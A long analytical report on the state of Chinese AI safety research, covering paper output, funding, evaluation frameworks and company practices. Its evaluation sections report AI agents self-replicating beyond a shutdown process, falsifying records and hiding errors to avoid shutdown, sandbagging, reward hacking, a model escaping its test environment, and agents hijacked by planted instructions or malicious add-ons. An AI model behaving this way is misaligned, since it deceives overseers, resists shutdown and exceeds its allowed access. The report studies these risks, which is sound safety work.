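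Whether 12% is low depends on China's total AI research output. ETO has 57 Chinese safety articles for every 100 American ones. A Chinese AI paper would be 57% as likely as an American one to concern safety if the two countries published equal numbers of AI papers, and about 28% as likely if China published twice as many.

Highly cited papers suggest that Chinese researchers are relatively weaker in safety than in AI as a whole. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index that China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Unless the index counts some papers for both countries, the United States had at most 59 of the 2024 papers, so China had at least 69 for every 100 American ones. Among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, ETO counts 56 Chinese articles for every 100 American ones. The exact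 gap means little, because the AI Index figure covers one year's top 100 papers and ETO's covers six years of a much larger group.

China's safety research still seems thin relative to its academic output, but it looks better when compared with the country's model building. The same index lists 50 top-tier models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, or 60 for every 100, which is close to the ratio for safety articles. Academic output is the fairer comparison because universities write most of the safety papers, while a handful of companies build the leading models.

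Safety research may not be keeping up with AI models in either country, even as the number of papers grows. Stanford's index found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in its performance rankings. According to AI News (2026), the index also shows a widening gap between what models can do and how rigorously anyone evaluates them for harm.

### Why output grew

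Output jumped around the end of 2023 and had risen again by mid-2025. A plausible cause has to fit the timing of both increases, but several popular explanations fit only one or neither.

The arrival of capable chatbots seems to be the best explanation for the jump. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes the American export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later as shocks to Chinese developers. Papers take months to produce, so a wave of them about a year after ChatGPT is roughly what one would expect. Many Chinese groups already worked on language processing or on attacks against image recognition, and large language models gave them a new and more prominent target.

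Open-weight models probably helped more later on. Researchers generally need a model's weights to see how it represents an idea or to remove knowledge from it. Chinese work on interpretability and unlearning grew in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model, and by June the monthly paper count had doubled from its 2024 average. The timing suggests that open weights contributed, but not every safety paper needs them. A Tsinghua team used doctored images to attack two closed American models, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Researchers outside China can also download DeepSeek's models, so open weights would raise safety output everywhere and can't easily explain a rise in China's share of it.

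New institutions are a weaker explanation for the growth in papers. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety and governance laboratories in July and September 2024, but by early 2025 Concordia AI had seen no further news of the Shanghai one. CnAISDA followed in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its launch as evidence that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks even as it promoted AI for economic growth. CnAISDA is a network without its own researchers, so it can't have written many of the additional papers, though it may have given its members, who were already publishing, more reason to continue.

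Standards work could explain part of the growth in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a draft list of possible standards that included loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks. Its 2026 priorities include agent safety and guardrails, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, and it has since issued a 90-page report on AI agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Such standards require new tests, and professors gain considerable standing when their methods become part of a standard. The link is clearest at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's AI safety group. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly that the standards work and the growth in research happened at about the same time. It would be stronger if many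 papers cited a draft standard as their reason for developing a test.

The effect of international attention on Chinese output is harder to assess. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for continued research on frontier AI safety. Chinese output jumped over the next few months, but many of those papers must have been under way before the summit. Domestic attention grew in 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, safety and governance forums rose from 10 of 133 (about 8%) to 15 of 107 (about 14%). The Zhongguancun Forum, a rival conference in Beijing, held no AI safety or governance forums in either year.

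The interest has since reached a wider public. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, summarised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after it appeared in January 2026. The summary was faithful and took the argument seriously. A large readership can draw students into a field, but students who read the essay that month are unlikely to have published papers by April.

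Researchers' tendency to follow trends may have mattered as much as any of these. According to the index in Caixin, mainland China's AI research was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a broader range. If safety became one of those topics, Chinese output would rise faster than American output without any decision by the state, and it could also fall faster when researchers moved on.

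### Who pays

No one has published a total for Chinese spending on AI safety research in 2026, so the evidence comes from budgets in related areas, complaints about funding and a few figures on company staff.

Local governments spend heavily on AI in general. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Shenzhen gave about 40 firms vouchers worth nearly 200 million yuan for training models in March 2025. Hangzhou's programme allocates 250 million yuan a year. The Yizhuang development zone in Beijing reimburses 30% of a firm's computing costs, up to 20 million yuan per firm. A company could spend some of the savings on safety tests, but the subsidies are meant for building and running models. They also go to firms, whereas most of the key safety groups are at universities. The subsidies are therefore very weak evidence of state funding for safety research.

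Chinese scientists have been asking for dedicated funding for safety research since at least early 2024, when experts discussed setting minimum levels for it. That September, Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists meeting in Venice called for global funding for safety research. These requests suggest that the field lacked the funding they sought.

Independent researchers seem to be worst off. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that they had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. EconoTimes tried to check this against figures on Chinese charity, but the figures weren't detailed enough. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, a category that covers far more than AI safety. Companies gave about 77% of all donations,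 so an independent group that wanted to criticise AI developers would be looking for support mainly from business.

Foreign foundations can't easily fill the funding gap. Under China's law on overseas non-profits, a foundation must either register an office in the country or work through a Chinese partner, which files the project with the authorities and receives the money in its own bank account. Corvino argues that these rules and the shortage of donors push researchers towards established institutions. The 20 university groups on Concordia AI's list are consistent with this, though universities would probably lead an academic field anyway. University support also helps explain how the number of papers can grow without much dedicated funding, since a professor with a salary, some doctoral students and a downloaded model can write a safety paper cheaply. Large experiments, or keeping a team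 on one problem for years, cost much more.

Chinese AI companies have the money for safety research but have assigned few people to it. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that managers prefer to put senior researchers on improving models and regard delays as too costly. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China whose students often work at these companies, so they can hear about staffing, but they are also seeking donations for a project to fill the gap.

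In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness, the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed is recruiting ten researchers worldwide and calls the department a long-term investment. If CMLKevin and Sun are right about staffing, ten hires would at least match the number of people a typical Chinese AI company now has working on AI safety.

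## What the research studies and what it has found

By November 2025, Concordia AI's database held more than 700 papers, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the research is on alignment, robustness, interpretability, evaluation of severe risks, or the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Research on robustness has been strong throughout. Work on evaluation and agent safety has become much stronger since 2025, while interpretability research still looks thin.

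### Alignment

The standard alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly, but people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. In 2024 Concordia AI noted that Chinese researchers were moving beyond improving this method to other problems, such as aligning several AI systems that work together. Peking University's alignment team and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the leading groups.

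The Shanghai laboratory has recently studied "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong answers in the training data could make a model dishonest. They fine-tuned (trained further) four open-weight models, three Chinese and one from Google, on errors in mathematics, coding and medicine. They then ran MASK, an American test of lying under pressure. It compares a model's answer to a neutrally worded question, taken as its belief, with its answer to the same question in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else.

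All four models became more dishonest, although the test was unrelated to the subjects of the training data. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. The researchers also mixed wrong medical answers into a clean training set in varying amounts. With only 1% bad data, the dishonesty rates of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B were still about 30 and 24 percentage points higher than those of the original models. Larger amounts of bad data did more harm, so cleaning the data helps, but a company would have to clean it almost perfectly.

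The bad data may have had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues compared each model with its original version rather than with a version fine-tuned only on the clean data, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for part of the rise. They also found that models became more dishonest after training on conversations that biased users liked, but those users were simulated.

### Robustness

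An attacker can get around a model's safeguards with a "jailbreak", a prompt that causes the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If the weights are public, an attacker can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. This is a particular concern in China because so many of its leading models are open-weight.

Issue 23 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises two 2025 attempts to deal with this. Researchers at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee. When an attacker fine-tunes such a model to be harmful, it loses its general ability to follow instructions, so it is of little use to the attacker. The method beat other defences on several benchmarks. But an attacker can start from a different model, so a defence like this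 protects the public only if the developers of most strong open-weight models adopt it.

Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua tried to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from AI models. Most "unlearning" methods only suppress information, and later training can bring it back. Their method erases the information from the model's internal representations with an irreversible mathematical operation. It did better than the alternatives on WMDP, an American benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Someone who already has the dangerous material could presumably still retrain the model on it.

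Chinese groups have also tested specialised biology models, which general chatbot tests don't cover. Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang University worked with Stanford and Princeton on SafeProtein, a benchmark built from 429 known toxins and viral proteins. The team tested whether protein-design models would reproduce these despite their safety filters, and its attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time. The filters clearly gave little protection, though a harmful sequence is still a long way from a weapon. A separate Zhejiang University team has trained protein models to avoid harmful designs while keeping their useful abilities.

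### Interpretability

If interpretability researchers could find a reliable internal sign that a model is lying, testers would no longer have to accept its answers without checking them.

More Chinese groups study the internal workings of AI models now than in 2024. In September 2025, Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba published Safe-SAIL, which uses sparse autoencoders to study safety. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Zhejiang University's NeuroBreak analyses the internal mechanisms behind jailbreaks, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has worked on "safety neurons". In March 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a paper on the origins of moral indifference inside language models, and a Peking University team published one on finding and reactivating hidden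 safety mechanisms.

The groups publishing on interpretability are serious, but a handful of papers doesn't show that it has become a larger part of the field, since the field's total output tripled between 2024 and April 2026. Much of the interpretability work is also aimed at locating the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests, which is useful for robustness but more modest than finding out whether a model has aims it conceals.

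### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, which sets out how to assess how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. The laboratory tested models against the framework in a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and Liu and colleagues followed with version 1.5 in February 2026. Elmgren and colleagues judged that the first evaluations built on global best practices.

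The framework breaks a risk down into three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is a security tool when a company's own engineers use it on an isolated network. The same capability becomes a threat when the environment and the source change, such as when a criminal group uses the model with internet access.

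This analysis is used to set two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as intolerable. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome, and it serves as an early warning. For example, if the red line were an AI system spreading across the internet beyond anyone's control, a yellow line might be a model that reliably copied itself in realistic tests. The two lines create three zones:

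- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

In 2025 the laboratory tested 18 models from China, the United States and France in seven risk areas, and none crossed a red line. In 2026 Liu and colleagues updated five of the areas, mostly with newer models, but gave scores without placing the models in zones.

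| Risk area | Zones in July 2025 | Main result in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green | No model completed the full chain of attacks |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion | Most models yellow | Models shifted another model's opinion in 82–99% of attempts |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data made models much more dishonest |
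| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | 10 of 11 models acted less safely after building up memories |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | 7 of 21 model versions set up an independent copy |
| Collusion between AI systems | Not placed in a zone | Not updated |

The missing zones make it hard to say whether the danger grew between the two reports. Liu and colleagues concluded that "current risks are manageable", which is how the 2025 report described the green zone, but they wrote that the persuasion results exposed critical safety risks. They also changed many of the tests, so comparing scores directly doesn't help much. A government that wanted to base a red line on this work would need to know which score counts as crossing it.

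The biology results have a different weakness. The laboratory tested what models knew about hazardous topics, whether they refused to share it, and whether they could find errors in laboratory procedures. It said it would need detailed threat modelling before making stronger claims, so "yellow not ruled out" means the question was still open. The 2025 report nevertheless warned that safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion had gradually worsened in newer models.

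*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites version 1.5 of the framework. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from Z.ai to produce a version for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Outside the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners have produced another set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

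### Cyberattacks, persuasion and deception

The laboratory's main cyber test is PACEbench. Many older tests give a model a single system that is certain to have a flaw, which makes attacking look easier than it is. PACEbench has 32 simulated environments of increasing realism. Seventeen contain one vulnerable machine; seven contain several machines, some of which may have no flaw; five require the model to break into one machine to reach the next; and three have a commercial-grade firewall. A model gets five attempts at each environment, and a perfect overall score is 1.

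Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. Claude solved 59% of the single-machine tasks but did much worse when it had to work out which machines were vulnerable. No model completed the hardest chain of attacks.

The report contradicts itself about firewalls. The text says that no model got past one, but the results table shows one success each in three tasks for Claude, GPT-5.2 and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The overall scores include these successes, and without them Claude's would be about 0.27. The text may be left over from the first version of PACEbench, in which none of seven models succeeded, as *AI Safety in China #24* reported. The discrepancy matters because an early-warning system needs to distinguish between no successes and the first few.

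Some of the scores also seem too low. Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored 0.012, well below a small ByteDance model. It may have refused the tasks or not worked properly with the testing software. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than they did. The tests also ended in January 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. By August, the risk indices in Concordia AI's independent monitoring had risen severalfold.

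CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for a simpler form of misuse, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT's test measures how much a model helps a person, while PACEbench measures what a model can do alone, so a model could do badly on PACEbench and still be useful to a criminal.

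Liu and colleagues also tested a defence in which one AI agent repeatedly attacked a system and another repaired it. After five rounds, the defending agent was fixing 90% of the flaws without breaking the service. When agents instead just cooperated on repairs, up to 60% of their fixes disrupted the service. Rival countries could share this kind of research relatively easily, although the attacking half could be misused.

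The persuasion results sound alarming but are harder to interpret. Ten models tried to change the opinion of another AI model, and any movement in the intended direction counted as success. Claude and Google's Gemini-3-Pro succeeded in 98.8% of conversations. In a second test, models tried to influence how another model voted, and success rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for a ByteDance model. AI models tend to be agreeable, as Liu and colleagues point out, so success in persuading them is weak evidence about persuading voters. In the laboratory's earlier experiments with human participants, which are better evidence, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

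Its earlier work on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, has a similar limit. Researchers told models to aim for a particular score on a general knowledge test, and the models that followed instructions best were also best at hiding their abilities. This shows that models can underperform when told to, but not that they do so without being told. The finding still matters for inspections, because a developer could give a model the same instruction beforehand.

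### Self-replication

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. The one using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 90%. In a March 2025 follow-up, the team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested had copied themselves.

Critics objected that the set-up made the task easy. The researchers told the systems to replicate, gave them software for running commands and ran them on a machine where they could access their own files. Under those conditions, replication mostly means copying files and starting a program. The systems didn't have to break into another computer, pay for computing power or avoid anyone trying to stop them. The studies did show that fairly small models could carry out all the steps unaided and overcome ordinary technical problems, but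 they provided little evidence that a model would try to replicate without being told to, or that it could keep itself running on the open internet.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory addressed the first gap by testing whether agents replicate without being told to. In its experiments, an agent runs an online service on a group of connected computers and is instructed to keep the service available. In one scenario demand surges, and in the other an automatic process keeps shutting down copies of the service. More than half of the 21 model versions tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to AI Safety in China.

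Liu and colleagues found that in the shutdown scenario, 18 of the 21 versions launched at least one extra copy in some of their runs, but only seven ever set up a separate copy that the shutdown process couldn't reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash launched copies in every run and made too many in 80% of them, but it set up a copy beyond the shutdown process's reach in only 20%. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

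The researchers describe the successful runs as escapes, but they may be less worrying than that, because a human administrator with the same instructions would probably start another copy too. The laboratory defines self-replication as copying a system's weights, code and software to other machines or clusters without supervision, yet in its test it also counts a new copy on the same cluster as self-replication. Making far more copies than the job requires is better evidence of a safety problem, because no sensible reading of the instructions calls for it.

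The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, tested models' ability to replicate separately from their tendency to try. Its RepliBench covers the steps a model would have to complete to replicate in the real world. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate successfully or would try to do so spontaneously.

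### Agents that put the task first

An agent that puts finishing a task ahead of following the rules can do harm even if it isn't trying to survive or spread. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models into situations where an agent could complete its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models had rates of misaligned behaviour above 65%. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified records and hid their errors to keep running. Others bent the rules to help the person or organisation they worked for.

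The researchers built these dilemmas so that an honest agent had to leave the task unfinished. The rates therefore show what agents do when a goal conflicts with a rule, not how often this happens in normal use. Models that reasoned better were no safer. They were less likely to deceive but more likely to break the rules openly and argue that this was justified.

A Fudan University team got a different result with AutoControl Arena, which builds test environments automatically. Files and databases in these environments run as real software and a language model supplies the dialogue, so researchers can produce realistic tests quickly. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour. In both studies, greater ability didn't make an agent safe, but the results differ on whether it makes misbehaviour easier to see. That may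 well depend on the agent's situation. The question matters greatly for oversight because a monitor that catches open rule-breaking may miss misbehaviour that is well disguised.

Agents can also learn unsafe behaviour from experience. Liu and colleagues gave 11 models a memory of past actions that had earned good feedback, and then a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. Ten of the 11 models became less safe, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed safe in every case. In customer service, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100%. A typical failure was offering a refund that nobody had authorised. The study used just 40 cases across the four fields, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

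In a larger test of 371 cases, almost all the agents used code from the internet that contained something malicious. The researchers then added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe.

| Model | Developer | Unsafe without reminder | Unsafe with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 84% | 21% |
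| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 82% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 94% | 70% |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 88% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 89% | 89% |

Chinese and American models performed about equally badly without the reminder, but with it three of the four American models improved greatly, and none of the Chinese models came close to them. One possible explanation is that the American models could recognise malicious code but didn't check for it unless reminded. A Google model graded the answers, which could have favoured Gemini, but that wouldn't explain the results for Claude or GPT-5.2. The laboratory deserves credit for publishing a comparison so unflattering to Chinese developers.

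One experiment had a more reassuring result. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions in response to what they read. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested them with 30 attacks. All four resisted more attacks than before, but the gains ranged from slight to considerable, and the safest model resisted only one more. Moltbook also had an unusual number of posts about security at the time, so agents that spent two days somewhere else might have written less protective instructions.

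Those agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program whose popularity in early 2026 made agent safety a national concern in China. Groups that don't often appear together responded. Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group worked on a security framework for OpenClaw, while CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found and repaired a flaw in it, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

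Other groups have built more general defences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG monitors an agent and identifies where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory reports that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, and has released it openly with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people checked. Tianjin University's AIR is designed for failures that preventive defences miss. It detects an incident, guides the agent through containing the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat, with success rates above 90%.

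Attacks are improving too. The SkillJect study hid malicious code in add-ons for coding agents, and its attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a cruder one. Existing filters caught obviously malicious instructions but missed those that looked like a normal part of the work. A defence such as AIR may therefore not keep its success rate above 90% for long once attackers know how it works.

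### How Chinese and American tests compare

Chinese and American researchers share many of their tools. The Shanghai AI Laboratory measured lying with MASK and hacking skills with Cybench, both from American researchers, and ran some of its general ability tests with Inspect AI, which is British government software. Peking University and Tsinghua used WMDP in their unlearning work. Most of the shared tools come from the West, but Chinese groups also contribute tests, such as PACEbench and Peking University's DeceptionBench. The Shanghai laboratory tests leading American and Chinese models side by side in its reports, which gives both countries results for models they know.

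CAICT's November 2025 safety report found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks test models in similar ways but focus on different topics. Foreign benchmarks emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. This is a fair description of Chinese testing as a whole, but the Shanghai reports are an exception and cover much the same dangers as American frontier evaluations.

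Agent security may be the easiest area for the US and China to compare findings. The Singapore Consensus cites NIST's work on testing whether attackers can hijack agents, as well as practical guidelines on agent security from CAICT and the Chinese company Tencent. Neither government wants an outsider to take control of its companies' agents, and the tests needn't involve biological weapons or political content.

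Biological risk is harder to measure. The Shanghai laboratory left it out of its 2026 update, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in some areas they lack thorough uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps real people do something dangerous. They rely on benchmark scores instead. A high score on a knowledge test might mean that a model would help a novice build a weapon, or only that it was trained on biology textbooks.

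Using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee comparable results either. A single reminder cut Gemini's rate of unsafe behaviour from 95% to 3%, so two laboratories could test the same model on the same tasks and reach opposite conclusions if only one included the reminder. The number of attempts, the time limit and the software that connects a model to its tools can also change a score. Laboratories also set different thresholds. Anthropic and Google each have their own policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, and a model below Google's threshold could still cross one of the yellow lines used in Shanghai.

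In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. A sensible first step would be for a Chinese and an American laboratory to run the same test on the same open-weight model, with the same instructions and tools, and compare their scores.

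## Whether Chinese developers and regulators act on the research

University and state researchers write most Chinese safety papers, but Alibaba decides when to release its Qwen models, and the internet regulator, the CAC, decides what to check before release. Until 2026 there was little public sign that research on severe risks changed either decision. Since then, several companies have delayed a release or withheld some of a model's abilities, and the regulator's standards committee has described loss of control in some detail, though very little of this is compulsory.

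### What the companies promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and compliance in the rest of the world was patchy.

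The domestic commitments that seventeen companies signed in December 2024 closely followed the ones from Seoul. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued them with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader disputed this in a comment under their article, writing that the second document was only a plan for future work, that no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little. But a company's own description of its compliance is much weaker evidence than test results, which SemiAnalysis found Chinese developers rarely publish by launch day.

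The documents that companies publish with their models also give little detail. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu gave at best a cursory account of how they had secured their systems. No Chinese technical paper mentioned testing for biological risks, although several developers had signed international commitments on biological weapons.

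Some American and European companies are also reticent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral didn't answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The whole industry scored lowest on existential safety.

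Outside tests show that some Chinese companies' models lost safeguards that earlier versions had. When the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, refusal rates on one set of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance, and from 34% to below 1% for MiniMax. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop, and Remler concludes that the developers add safety measures afterwards to match published scores.

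The timing alone can't prove that motive. But if Remler is right, published tests influence Chinese developers, at least when the results are embarrassing and the problem is easy to fix. Training a model to refuse a known type of question is fairly easy. Testing whether an agent would resist a shutdown takes more work, and few customers ask for it.

### Delayed releases and withheld abilities

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, but delayed releasing the weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI as saying this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject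 malicious tasks.

The weights were public by 22 October, about two months later. Anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the training against malicious tasks, which an attacker can try to remove by fine-tuning. The delay gave defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers had the model. It is also the most plausible case of research reaching a company, since Z.ai staff had worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models. That doesn't show that the framework caused the delay, which also let Z.ai sell access to the model for two months without competition from free copies.

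Other companies took steps in the autumn. ByteDance's AI unit announced its department for alignment and preparedness. Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models and that DeepSeek was working against "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. DeepSeek then published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

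Ma also describes an unusually candid disclosure by MiniMax. In tests, the company found that its M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses, and could combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences and restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version. It will offer those abilities separately to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. This keeps dangerous abilities from criminals, but also from foreigners who could find them valuable.

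These steps don't fit easily with what Alvin Wang Graylin heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin reported for Asia Society that leading laboratories followed the government's rules, already found them burdensome, and generally didn't treat safety as a research priority of their own. Their plans largely left out loss of control. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners on testing.

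Most of the companies' announcements came after the conference, so Graylin's account may be somewhat out of date, but it still explains the pattern fairly well. Nearly all the concrete restrictions concern cyberattacks, where the danger is immediate, the company may be a victim, and the government has an obvious interest. On loss of control, ByteDance has a new department, DeepSeek has done some work on agents that game their training, and MiniMax has described its model breaking out. No Chinese company has yet reported holding back a model because the model might act against its operators.

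### How Concordia AI measures the risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests leading Chinese and foreign models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each area, it scores a model's dangerous capabilities and how safely the model behaves, then combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with dangerous capability and falls as safety improves.

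Suppose, as a simplification, that the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model accepts. A model that scored 50 and accepted 20% of these requests would have an index of 50 × 0.2 = 10. If its successor scored 80 and still accepted 20%, its index would be 16, even though its safeguards were no worse. The developer would have to cut acceptance to 12.5% to bring the index back to 10, so measured risk can rise even when safeguards improve.

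In the year covered by *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the maximum index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The maximum index is the highest that any model has reached so far, so it can't fall, and one reckless release can raise it even while most developers improve. The results for individual companies are more informative. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had low indices throughout, while those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then declined in some areas.

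Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that companies already know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the same methods help them comply with content rules. Nobody has an equally simple way to ensure that an agent stays honest when its task conflicts with its instructions. The finding also covers non-Chinese models, so it isn't evidence of a specifically Chinese failure.

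In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold and that the risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17% to 50% over the earlier year. Models became much stronger in 2026, especially at hacking, but Concordia AI had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If the new version uses harder tests or combines the scores differently, part of the rise could come from the change in method. Running the same older models through both versions would show whether it does.

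### What American testers found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, assessed DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December. Remler reports that CAISI found agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and stole passwords.

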